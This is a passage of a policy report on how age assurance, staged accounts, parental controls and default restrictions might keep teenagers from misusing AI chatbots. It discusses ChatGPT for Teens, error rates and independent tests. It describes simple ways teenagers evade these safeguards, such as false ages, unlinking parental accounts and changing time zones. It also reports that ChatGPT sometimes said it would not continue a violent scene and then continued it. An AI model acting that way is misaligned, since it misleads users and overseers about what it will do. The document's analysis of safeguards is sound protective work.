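Linking a parent to the account would help some families and harm others. The digital rights group EFF objects that the CHATBOT Act would impose one federally designed monitoring system on families that supervise technology in different ways. The same objection applies to a compulsory learner stage. A teenager may also have good reasons to ask about health or sexuality without a parent watching. Letting the parent see which functions the teenager can use, but not the conversations, would avoid some of that harm.

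*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, is more favourable to parental involvement. It calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but right to emphasise parents, and argues that good parental controls suit different families better than bans or sweeping age limits. This argument is more persuasive for screen time or violent content than for misuse, because when the victim may be someone else's child, one family's preference shouldn't settle which tools a teenager can use.

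Stages also require a company to know more about its users. The Cato Institute warns that restrictions on young people's chatbot use could increase the collection of sensitive data and make useful tools harder for everyone to reach. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* criticises the bill's requirement for full age verification. A record of each user's stage and violations would add to the data at risk. The burden would fall on nearly every teenager, although few seem to have made fake nudes of people they know.

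Voluntary staged access could put responsible companies at a disadvantage. If one service restricts photo editing for six months and its rivals don't, teenagers can leave, and some may choose a service with weaker safeguards. Graduated driver licensing avoids this problem because the state controls all licences. Staged accounts would need common rules across the main services to work the same way, and even those rules would not cover a model running on someone's own computer.

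Of the three invented users, the 15-year-old is the most likely to benefit from the system, if his friends' enthusiasm fades before he finds another tool. The 17-year-old could still get writing help at every stage, and a message from a fictitious seller looks much like an ordinary one. Restrictions on bulk messaging might slow his fraud, but he has weeks to send messages by hand.

A system for minors would not restrict the 30-year-old. A company could put every new account through the stages regardless of age, as New Jersey does with new drivers. That would also limit what a banned user could do right after opening another account. But if the 30-year-old had used the service for years, she would already have full access on the evening of the quarrel.

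## Age assurance

A company can't give teenagers a restricted account unless it knows which users are teenagers. Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age group. It doesn't prevent misuse by itself, but it lets a company apply exposure limits to young people without restricting everyone else. Even a perfect system would leave impulsive adults' access unchanged.

### How each method works

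*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer et al., 2026) reviews the main ways of establishing age online. The table lists them, along with self-declaration.

| Method | How it works | What it reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user ticks a box or enters a date of birth | A claimed age | Anyone can lie |
| Document check | The user photographs an official document, often with a selfie | Usually name, date of birth and face | Excludes people without documents |
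| Facial age estimation | Software estimates age from a photo or video | An image of the face | Often wrong by several years |
| Inference | The company analyses how someone uses an account | Habits and interests | Needs a history of use |
| Device or app store signal | The phone stores an age and tells apps the age group | An age group | Depends on the age entered at set-up |
| Parental confirmation | A parent sets limits or approves access | Some of the child's activity | Depends on the parent taking part |

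A lie about age at sign-up can affect an account for years. If a 10-year-old claims to be 13 to open an account, the account will show him as 18 when he is 15.

Document checks are the most reliable method. Comparing a selfie with the document photo makes it harder for a child to use a parent's passport. A bank or government agency that already knows the user can also confirm their age, so the user does not have to give documents to another company. However, the bank may then learn which service its customer is visiting.

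Facial age estimation needs no documents, but it works worst on teenagers and young adults. Lueks and colleagues cite American government tests from 2024 in which even the best software misjudged teenagers' ages by an average of three to five years. No program placed more than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their true age. A service can allow for this by asking anyone who looks under 25 for a document, but many young adults would then have to show one.

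Inferring age from behaviour requires nothing extra from the user. It can continue for as long as the account exists, so it may reveal that a child has taken over an adult's account. It works poorly for users close to 18, because 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds behave much alike.

According to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, Apple's device signal uses a birth date entered during phone setup, ideally with a parent involved, while Google uses information it already holds. Apps can check whether the user is old enough but don't receive the exact birth date. A child can get around either system with a second phone.

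Parental controls can be very effective on a child's own device, partly because they can block software used to evade other age checks. They are harder to use across the internet, because a website can't easily confirm that the adult giving permission is the child's parent.

### The two errors

An age check can misclassify a minor as an adult, which leaves the minor with full access, or an adult as a minor, which restricts the adult unnecessarily. Systems that estimate age typically give each account a score for how likely its user is to be under 18, and the company restricts accounts that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more minors but also restricts more adults. Reducing both errors at once requires a better system or more information about users.

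Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 10% belong to minors. The table shows how the results might change with the threshold.

| Threshold | Minors caught | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 75% | 2% | 25,000 | 18,000 | 19% |
| Middle | 88% | 5% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 34% |
| Low | 95% | 15% | 5,000 | 135,000 | 59% |

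At the middle threshold, the system correctly flags 88,000 minors and wrongly flags 45,000 adults. About a third of the people it flags are adults, even though it flags only one adult in 20, because the service has nine times as many adults as minors. If only 2% of the service's users were minors, nearly three-quarters of the people flagged by the same system would be adults.

The burden looks heavier still when the aim is to prevent misuse. At the 1% rate in Thorn's survey, the 100,000 minors on this service would include about 1,000 who had made a fake nude of someone else. The middle threshold would catch 880 of them, along with about 87,000 other minors and 45,000 adults. It may catch fewer than 880, because a teenager who wants these functions has more reason than most to lie about his age.

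Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what the restrictions take away, which is another reason to keep them narrow.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

OpenAI began introducing age prediction to ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. The system uses an account's behaviour and data to infer whether its user is probably under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include the account's age, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. The company's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that people discuss. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT when it isn't confident about a user's age.

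Someone whose account moves to the teen version can stay on it or prove their age through Persona, an outside company. Persona may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. Once Persona has verified someone, OpenAI stops running age prediction on their account.

Neither of OpenAI's pages gives an error rate. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. According to The Decoder, about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would class about 12 million of them as adults. The 88% in the worked example matches the Journal's report, but the 5% for adults is only an illustration.

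Some adults end up in the teen version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many of them are mainly annoyed at having to hand over more personal details to correct the mistake.

An independent test, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), found that the system missed every account it should have caught. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds but wrote like young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about things like locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing parents to drive them around. The system moved none of the accounts to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies.

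If the system missed only 12% of minors and each account were an independent trial, the chance of it missing even three in a row would be

0.12³ ≈ 0.2%

But these accounts weren't a random sample. They all gave an adult's age, which is one of the system's signals, and the testers used them in similar ways for only a week. The 12% figure could be roughly right for minors in general but far too low for teenagers who lie about their age when they sign up.

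In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) argues that OpenAI should either identify teenagers much faster or require stronger checks before giving them access. Speed also matters for preventing misuse. The 15-year-old needs only a few minutes to misuse the system, so if he had just opened his account, age detection that takes more than a week would come too late.

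### Recognising minors from what they write

Chatbots are good at using an age they are told but much worse at working it out themselves. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity in December 2025 and January 2026. It gave each chatbot messages written in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, then asked it to guess the user's age.

When a message gave the child's age, birthday or school year, the chatbots correctly identified the child as under 13 in 93–99% of cases. With a single indirect clue, such as a favourite television programme, they did so in 19% of cases. After six such clues the rate rose to 42%, but most of the correct identifications were of the youngest children. For 11-year-olds, the rate was only 7%.

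The chatbots did better with prompts written to suggest a teenager, placing the user between 13 and 17 in 78–87% of cases. Those prompts contained clues to age, such as a question about getting into a school football team. Image tools are harder to protect in this way than chatbots that people talk to for hours, because a request to edit a photograph might contain no such clues.

None of the five chatbots blocked a user in any of the 720 experiments with child personas, although their policies generally bar children under 13. The researchers then built a chatbot and instructed it to end the conversation once it was confident that the user was under 13. It did so in 59 of the 60 experiments in which a single message stated the child's age. Acting on a stated age is therefore technically easy, so companies can't blame technical limits for failing to do it.

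More elaborate systems can infer age from indirect clues. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one that collects evidence over a whole conversation. It links each clue to the person it describes, so that a mother discussing her son's exams isn't mistaken for a schoolchild, and it must base its decision on specific passages.

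The researchers tested the system on 1,665 synthetic Chinese dialogues in which the speaker never stated an age or life stage. Half of the speakers were minors. The system identified 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of the speakers it flagged were minors. The same model with a simpler prompt identified 88.2%, and 83.2% of the speakers it flagged were minors.

The 93.6% figure would be lower on most real services, because they have far more adults than minors. The results imply that the system wrongly flagged about 6% of adults as minors. If 10% of a service's users were minors, only about 62% of the people the system flagged would actually be minors.

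One of the experiments also shows that catching slightly more minors can mean wrongly restricting many more adults. Without the component that supplied background information and similar cases, the system caught 92.3% of minors instead of 90.4%, but it wrongly flagged about 14% of adults. In a service with 1,000,000 users, 10% of them minors, removing that component would catch about 1,800 more minors and restrict about 72,000 more adults.

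Error rates in real use could be higher or lower. The adult speakers in the test were designed to resemble teenagers, which made the task harder, but synthetic conversations may contain clearer clues than real ones. Some conversations may not contain enough information to judge the speaker's age. When 50 adults judged 40 dialogues, selected to include more of the difficult ones, they were right 73% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the system's output alone for high-stakes automated decisions.

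### Effectiveness, side effects and acceptance

Lueks and colleagues rate four approaches on how reliably they establish age, how much harm they cause, and how readily people accept them.

| Approach | Reliability | Side effects | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification with documents or by an institution that knows the user | High | High | High |
| Estimation from the face or voice | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
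| Inference from behaviour | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low |
| Parental control | High, if parents use it | Low | Medium |

These ratings are expert judgements, and the "high" for acceptance of document checks looks generous. In an Australian survey that the review cites, two-thirds of adults were comfortable proving their age online with an identity document, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice recording and 16% for tracking of their activity. But in a British poll, large majorities supported age checks in principle, while only 37% said they would prove their own age to use social media and 19% to use a dating app.

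Parental control has the best combination of ratings, but many parents don't use it. In one survey the review cites, about 47% of parents made full use of the controls on their children's smartphones.

No approach in the table is both reliable and unobtrusive unless parents take part. A sensible compromise is to infer users' ages first and ask for stronger evidence only from people who dispute the result. OpenAI's system works roughly this way. Its main weakness is that teenagers whom it mistakes for adults never have to prove their age.

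### Real names and self-declaration on companion apps

Chinese internet services generally register users under their real names, often through a phone number linked to an identity document, and the law requires many services to offer a "minor mode" with restricted content or hours. American services, by contrast, can generally take users' word for their age, according to Transformer. Companion apps in English, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, have tended to do so. Some services have begun to go further, including Character.AI, which has announced that it estimates users' ages.

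Real-name registration makes it harder for users to lie about their age, but this helps only if the service uses the registered age to apply its minor mode. If a child signs up with a parent's phone number, or if someone has to switch the mode on, registration may work little better than a tick-box asking users to confirm their age. It also removes anonymity for every adult on the service.

Strict checks would add to the sensitive information that companion apps already hold, and an identity check could link a user's legal name to months of intimate conversation. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the policies of three Western and three Chinese apps for romantic companionship. All six collect account details and users' communications, and most set only vague limits on how long they keep data, such as "for as long as necessary".

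### Evasion and displacement

Some people avoid age checks by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be in another country. Others move to services that don't check. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) reports that researchers observed both responses after Louisiana and other American states required age checks on pornography sites. In the month after similar British rules took effect, sites that ignored them had large increases in UK visitors.

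These changes show that displacement happens, but not how many minors still reached pornography. Many of the people who moved may have been adults who didn't want to show identification.

Tech Policy Press warns that children could likewise move from well-known chatbots to foreign services or to models run on their own computers. Age checks on mainstream chatbots probably don't worsen this problem much for fake nudes, because those chatbots should refuse such requests from everyone. The concern is greater for functions that adults may legitimately use, such as copying a voice. Age checks also aren't the right remedy for nudification sites, because adults aren't entitled to make fake nudes of people without their consent either.

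An older friend or relative can also pass a check on a child's behalf. This works especially well when a service checks only once and stores the result. The 17-year-old has weeks to find someone willing to help, or he could use an older brother's account.

The 15-year-old is unlikely to set up a way around the age check while his friends are watching. But he may have done so months earlier for an unrelated reason, such as avoiding limits on homework help, and he would then already have full access when he acts on impulse.

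### Privacy, anonymity, exclusion and speech

A company can't identify minors without checking adults too, so everyone loses some privacy. Joe Mullin of EFF told Transformer that every form of age verification invades privacy. Identity documents and face images attract hackers, and companies or governments could use them for other purposes.

The danger is probably greater at small companies. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025) argues that public scrutiny gives OpenAI strong reasons to protect this data, while smaller firms may be tempted to make money from it. It notes that Character.AI's privacy policy let the company share users' data with advertising partners.

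The best technical reply is a privacy-preserving credential. It works in three steps:

1. The user proves their age once to a trusted issuer, such as a government agency or bank.
2. The issuer places a digitally signed credential on the user's phone.
3. When a service asks, the phone produces a mathematical proof that the user is old enough.

A zero-knowledge proof can show a service that a user is over the age limit without revealing anything else. A well-designed credential also prevents the issuer from seeing where people use it and services from recognising the same person by their proofs. Lueks and colleagues report that the EU's digital identity framework requires all these protections. Simpler designs give the user a batch of single-use vouchers, but the issuer can still track where they are used.

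Alexis Hancock of EFF argues that even a zero-knowledge proof can leak information over time. If someone fails a check for being over 18 one week and passes it the next, the service can work out roughly when they were born and add that to a profile. This applies especially to services with user accounts, which include most chatbots.

Credentials also make sharing harder to detect. An adult can obtain one on a child's phone, and better cryptography won't show who uses the phone afterwards. A company could monitor behaviour for signs of a change of user, but credentials are meant to avoid that kind of surveillance, so a system with strong privacy has to tolerate some evasion.

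Document checks can exclude people who are old enough but can't prove it. Transformer cites estimates that 2.6 million Americans have no government identification and 34.5 million have none that is up to date. Young people and people of colour are more likely to be affected. Facial age estimation can help some people who lack valid identification, but some systems are less accurate for women and people of colour.

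Age checks may also discourage lawful speech. An adult might avoid asking a chatbot about an illness or an unpopular political view if the question could be traced to their passport. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. The ruling helps supporters of age checks, but it doesn't settle whether a government may require them for a general chatbot, where most conversations have nothing to do with sex.

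Companies could avoid much of this harm by leaving ordinary conversation open and checking age only for a few risky functions. A user could get help with an essay without revealing anything, but would have to prove their age to copy a voice. This would affect far less speech than checking age before any use. It would also better fit the aim of preventing misuse, since few conversations give anyone the means to hurt another person.

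### Age-check laws

Many age-check laws were written for pornography sites or social networks and are hard to apply to chatbots. More than 20 American states require checks on sites where a substantial share of the content, typically a third, is pornographic. A chatbot has no fixed library of content, so that share cannot be measured.

| Place | Main rule | Bearing on AI services |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Highly effective" checks for pornography; proportionate measures on services that children are likely to use | Ofcom says the Online Safety Act covers generative AI, but how to apply some duties was still unsettled in 2025 |
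| Australia | Under-16s barred from social media since 10 December 2025 | Aimed at social networks, not general chatbots |
| European Union | Online platforms open to minors must protect them proportionately | Guidelines encourage age checks for high-risk uses, but platforms need not collect extra data to establish age |
| California | Operating systems must collect users' ages at set-up | Apps can receive an age group from the device |
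| United States, federal | The GUARD Act bill would require a "reasonable age verification process" | Would apply directly to chatbot companies |

Australia shows that a legal duty can lead to large-scale action. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts belonging to under-16s there. That number doesn't measure how many others stayed on or opened new accounts.

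British data protection rules let services likely to attract children treat every user as a child instead of checking ages. An AI service that did this would give everyone the safer version. That would also cover impulsive adults, but all adults would lose whatever functions it left out.

The GUARD Act would let companies use any "commercially reasonable method" of checking age. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

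Federal law gives companies a reason not to find out how old their users are. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits the collection of data from children under 13, but it applies to general-audience services only when they have "actual knowledge" of a child's age. A company that checks ages may therefore take on legal duties that a competitor avoids by not checking. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* argues that telling a chatbot "I am 9 years old" should count as actual knowledge, and calls on regulators to make this clear.

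A California law signed in October 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 reduces developers' incentive to avoid learning their users' ages. A developer who receives an age signal from a user's device counts as knowing that user's age group. The law doesn't require proof of age, however, so the signal will be accurate only if the person who set up the device entered the correct age.

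## Default restrictions in products for young people

Once a company has decided that a user is probably a teenager, it has to choose what the account can do. Most companies start with default restrictions, which apply unless someone authorized removes them. How well these prevent misuse depends on what they restrict and who can remove them.

### Why defaults matter

People tend to keep the option already selected for them. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues give three reasons in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019). Keeping the default takes no effort, people may read it as advice from whoever set it, and they may treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching.

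A meta-analysis of default effects combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared uptake of an option when it was already on with uptake when people had to switch it on themselves. The default raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. At that average effect, if 40% of families would switch on a safety setting themselves, about 67% would have it if it were already on. But the effect varied widely. Ten results showed no clear effect, and two showed lower uptake when the option was already on.

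The true average effect may be smaller, because journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected for this bias in research on nudges, which are changes to how choices are presented. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was too weak to show whether any effect remained. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes another correction that put the average for all nudges at about zero.

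Jachimowicz and colleagues had looked for the same bias and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing, although they warned that their test is unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably do change behaviour, but 27 points looks too high. It is also an average over choices such as organ donation and retirement saving, which many people willingly put off. A teenager who badly wants a particular picture has a much stronger reason to change a setting.

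### Who can undo the restriction

A default restriction that teenagers can turn off themselves mainly affects those who don't care much about it, while one that needs a parent's approval to turn off can also stop those who do. ChatGPT has both kinds, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and tests by Common Sense Media.

| Setting on a teenager's account | Default | What the teenager can do about it |
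|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | On | Can't switch it off, though a linked parent may be able to |
| Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode | Off | Delete a short prefix from the message |
| Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Off | Change the time zone on the device |
| Image generation | On | Use it, unless a linked parent has switched it off |

While their ChatGPT accounts are linked to a parent's, teenagers can't change the settings the parent manages, but they can unlink the accounts at any time. ChatGPT then notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the settings.

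A parental lock of this kind therefore depends partly on deterrence, because the teenager has to care that a parent will find out. That consequence is far more certain than most penalties for misusing AI. Unlinking also takes a few steps, which might stop the 15-year-old while his friends wait, but the 17-year-old could unlink his account on a quiet afternoon and tell his parents he needed it for homework.

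Research on social media suggests that teenagers often can't tell how firm a protection is. For *A Necessary Evil* (2026), researchers watched 11 teenagers think aloud as they completed six privacy and safety tasks on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. The protections were less firm and less predictable than the teenagers had expected, and they adjusted to this. *Available but Not Usable* (2026) argues that a safeguard should last long enough to be meaningful and that users should be able to check that it is working.

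### Four kinds of restriction

Restrictions can remove a capability, block a request, slow the user down or notify an adult. Most restrictions in products for teenagers protect the teenager using the product.

| What it does | Example | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a capability | A parent switches off image generation | Other people, if the capability could be used against them |
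| Refuses a request | The chatbot declines sexual roleplay | The user |
| Refuses a request | The chatbot declines to undress a classmate's photograph | Other people |
| Slows the user down | A reminder to take a break | The user |
| Notifies an adult | An alert about self-harm | The user |
| Notifies an adult | A notice that the company has closed the account over violent conversations | Other people |

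Removing a capability is the most dependable way to prevent misuse on that service, because it works whatever the user is thinking and doesn't require software to recognise a harmful request. It is also the least selective way, since a teenager without image generation can't use it to make a poster for the school play.

Refusal is more precise but can also do harm. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners about chatbots' replies to young people in trouble. They note that benchmarks often count a refusal as safe even though it may harm a young person who is reluctant to seek help. Refusing to make a fake nude deprives the user of nothing they are entitled to. But a crude filter might also refuse to talk to a girl who has just found a fake nude of herself, because her message would contain many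 of the same words as a request to make one.

Notifying a parent is not always safe either. Egal and Taskin (2026) point out in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* that the parent may be the person hurting the child. This is a serious objection to alerts about distress, and it also applies to alerts about misuse, since a violent parent who learns that his son has made a fake nude may beat him.

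The main weakness of alerts in preventing misuse is that they arrive after the request. An alert can help adults stop a fraud that takes weeks, but it is probably too late to stop an image that takes a few minutes to make.

### What ChatGPT for Teens promised

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and restrictions within the ordinary app, on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it applies automatically to users who give an age between 13 and 17 and to those whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18.

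OpenAI promised stronger default protections in areas such as self-harm, violence, eating disorders and explicit sexual content. It also said ChatGPT would avoid romantic language, not suggest that it had feelings, steer students away from shortcuts on homework, and remind teenagers to take breaks. Parents with linked accounts would receive alerts about eating disorders in addition to the existing alerts about other serious risks.

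Most of these restrictions concern harm to the teenager. The functions most useful for harming someone else stay on unless a linked parent switches them off. They include creating and editing images, browsing public websites with a built-in browser, and letting code that ChatGPT runs connect to online services. One of the five screens that introduce teenagers to the product includes the words "Create images worth sharing". OpenAI's other safeguards still apply, so ChatGPT should refuse to make a fake nude even when image generation is on. But if defaults are as powerful as the research suggests, most families will leave these functions on.

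### What the testers found

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. In October, the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual roleplay, and it generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The share of replies that encouraged teenagers in crisis to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%, but the share that named a crisis hotline fell from 33% to 23%. ChatGPT also sometimes said it wouldn't play out a violent scene and then continued it.

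Softer restrictions did little to stop testers who wanted to get round them. When Study mode was off, a homework reminder appeared in 91% of attempts to have ChatGPT complete an assignment. ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 attempts, compared with about 80% of attempts before the launch. The testers had set out to get the answers, so this doesn't show how often a reminder would change what a real student does. Using ChatGPT to do homework also differs from misuse that harms someone else. But the result suggests that a reminder offering a better option is a poor way to stop someone who already knows what he wants.

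Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split into several chats.

The alerts to parents performed worst. Testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. Separate tests that lasted for weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The other two came after the launch, within an hour of testing on the relevant topics.

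### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed the methods and conclusions of the testing. *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports OpenAI's objection that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The company told the institute that alerts cannot begin until about three hours after accounts are linked, and later added this delay to its help pages.

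This could explain many of the missing alerts. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but it didn't publish how many. It believes alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single message is. That is a guess based on only four alerts. A better test would be to link the accounts, wait a day and repeat the conversations.

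OpenAI responded to other criticisms in *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026). It said it had deliberately made Study Hours flexible after consulting teenagers and education experts. It also said its system can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, though users get some extra protection in the meantime. The institute's test of accounts registered to adults lasted half that long. According to OpenAI, its larger-scale data showed that under-18s were seeing hotline details more often, not less.

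Both hotline figures could be right, because real teenagers don't write the same prompts as the testers. The testing periods also came one after the other, so changes to the underlying model could explain some of the differences. The institute receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, although this evidently did not lead to a favourable rating.

The reply about Study Hours matters most for judging other default restrictions. OpenAI meant the feature as encouragement, while the institute judged it as an enforced restriction. Flexible limits may be sensible for homework, where a bad choice mostly harms the teenager who makes it, but they make less sense where it mostly harms someone else.

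### Whether anyone tested misuse

The published assessment doesn't show whether ChatGPT for Teens makes it harder to hurt other people. Testers did not try image generation, voice mode or group chats. Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* lists five kinds of severe harm to look for, one of which includes "synthetic media harm" alongside sexual exploitation and grooming. But the assessment reports no attempt to make a fake image of a classmate, write a scam or harass anyone.

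The tests of alerts covered suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, but not the notice that parents should receive when OpenAI closes a teenager's account over violence.

Other researchers do test chatbots for misuse. Egal and Taskin examined 17 sets of safety categories and found that 25 of the 144 categories they could classify concerned the user's intentions. Cha and colleagues left out young people who deliberately seek help with violence because they thought existing evaluations covered such users well. Those evaluations can show whether a model refuses harmful requests, but not whether a teenager's account is safer for other people than an adult's.

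Researchers could test fairly simply whether a product's teen version prevents more misuse than its adult version. They could send the same requests from accounts registered to a 15-year-old, a 17-year-old and a 30-year-old, including requests for humiliating edits to photographs of consenting adults, messages written in another person's name, and sales pitches for goods that don't exist. If the results were the same for all three accounts, the teen version would do nothing extra to prevent misuse, however well it protected teenagers themselves.

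### Other products and parental controls

Other companies' protections for teenagers have also had poor ratings. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists Google's Gemini with teen protections as "High Risk" and Meta AI as "Unacceptable Risk". These ratings combine many kinds of harm, so they can't show which product is hardest to misuse. Character.AI went further by moving to bar under-18s from its chatbots instead of relying on filters.

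Schools can give an adult more control than most consumer apps do. Teachers grant access to AIS.chat, a chatbot for German schools, and can limit how long and how much each student uses it. Students can therefore misuse it only in a setting that a teacher controls, but they can still turn to other chatbots on their phones.

Many parents never set up the controls available to them. In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), 49% of families with smartphone access had parental controls on the device, while 68% had at least one household rule. Where families did use controls, 81–86% of parents and children said they worked, depending on the control. Families who found the controls useless may have stopped using them, which would inflate these figures.

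Chatbots present a further problem, because parents may not know that their child uses one. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American parents said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said they did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. If parents who know about the use set up controls as often as families do on phones, the share of all parents with controls on a chatbot would be

0.51 × 0.49 ≈ 25%

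This is only a rough guide, since the surveys asked different people about different things. The real share could easily be lower because a parent has to create a ChatGPT account and persuade the teenager to accept the link. In August, Torney and Radesky wrote in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that they did not know how many accounts were linked. They also argued that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

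A restriction that a parent must switch on will miss most teenagers, while one that is on by default covers every teenager the company identifies unless a parent switches it off. Keeping a function such as altering photographs of real people off until a parent agrees is therefore a much stronger restriction than leaving it on until a parent objects.

### Losing young users to unrestricted products

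Default restrictions don't protect young people who switch to a product without them. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, call one version of this problem "protective-design pre-emption". Companies release general chatbots first and products for children later, after children are used to the general ones. Free access, better performance and friends who use the same app make switching to a children's product even less attractive.

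OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT almost three years after releasing it. Khanmigo, an AI tutor for students, launched a few months after ChatGPT, but at first only for American adults. Children now need a paid subscription to use it.

Among children who had access to an AI platform made for children, more than half used another one most often. Only 4% named an educational or school platform as their main one. In Estonia, upper-secondary students received a national learning app called ITI in January 2026, but the foundation behind it found that they still used other platforms more often. Students often complained that ITI asked too many questions, and they switched when they disliked its answers.

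Young people who leave a restricted product for an ordinary chatbot may learn less. Hallitschke and colleagues describe a trial in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had practised without AI. Those who used a restricted version that gave hints did not score significantly differently from the students without AI.

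None of this measures how many young people leave because of restrictions. The researchers acknowledge that they did no original study and that the effect "remains to be systematically measured". Students may have preferred ChatGPT to ITI because it was better, more familiar, or able to help with things other than school. ChatGPT for Teens also avoids part of the problem, since teenagers keep their existing app and account.

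For misuse, it matters more where people go than how many leave. A student who gives up a school tutor for ChatGPT still meets filters and company monitoring. One who gives up ChatGPT for a nudification site meets neither. Suppose a restriction cuts the average harm done by would-be misusers who stay from 1 unit to 0.4, but those who move to an unmonitored tool do 3 units. If *m* is the share who move, the restriction reduces total harm only when

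0.4 × (1 − *m*) + 3*m* < 1

which means that *m* has to be below about 23%. The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The share is probably smaller among impulsive users than among determined ones, so the same restriction could work well on the 15-year-old and badly on the 17-year-old.

Mainstream chatbots should refuse to make fake nudes even if refusal drives some teenagers to tools with weaker safeguards, because otherwise the chatbots would be producing the images. That risk is a better argument against broad restrictions on ordinary functions, which might lead many teenagers to start using such tools for harmless reasons and so have them at hand when they feel an impulse to misuse them.

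### How teenagers react

Teenagers accept some limits, as the title of *A Necessary Evil* suggests. Its participants treated the platforms as the authority on what protection should look like. That gives companies some influence, because a teenager who sees a restriction as normal may never look for a way round it.

Limits on relationships with chatbots can provoke much stronger feelings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that software had classed as probably written by teenagers. Some users felt guilt, grief or distress about their companions even though they knew their companions were artificial. Platform changes and service interruptions could feel like disruptions to a relationship. People who post on these forums are probably unusually attached, and the researchers could not verify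 their ages, so the study doesn't show how common such reactions are.

Restricting tools that digitally undress people in photographs should cause young users little of the distress that can follow changes to an AI companion. Companies that want to keep young users can therefore firmly restrict functions that harm others and take more care when changing a companion that a lonely teenager relies on.

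### Which limits should apply to everyone

Age is a poor guide to who needs restricting. In the 11-country study by Icenogle and colleagues, age explained little of the variation in psychosocial maturity. Restrictions that end at 18, such as ChatGPT's teen protections, apply to many prudent 16-year-olds but not to impulsive adults.

A better starting point is to ask whom a function can hurt and how much legitimate use it has.

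| Function | Example | Sensible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harms others and has no legitimate use | Making a fake nude of a real person without consent | Refuse everyone |
| Useful, but easy to turn against someone | Altering a real person's face, copying a voice | A short pause for everyone; off by default for teenagers |
| Mainly risky for the user | Romantic roleplay, chatting through the night | On the teen version by default; optional for adults |

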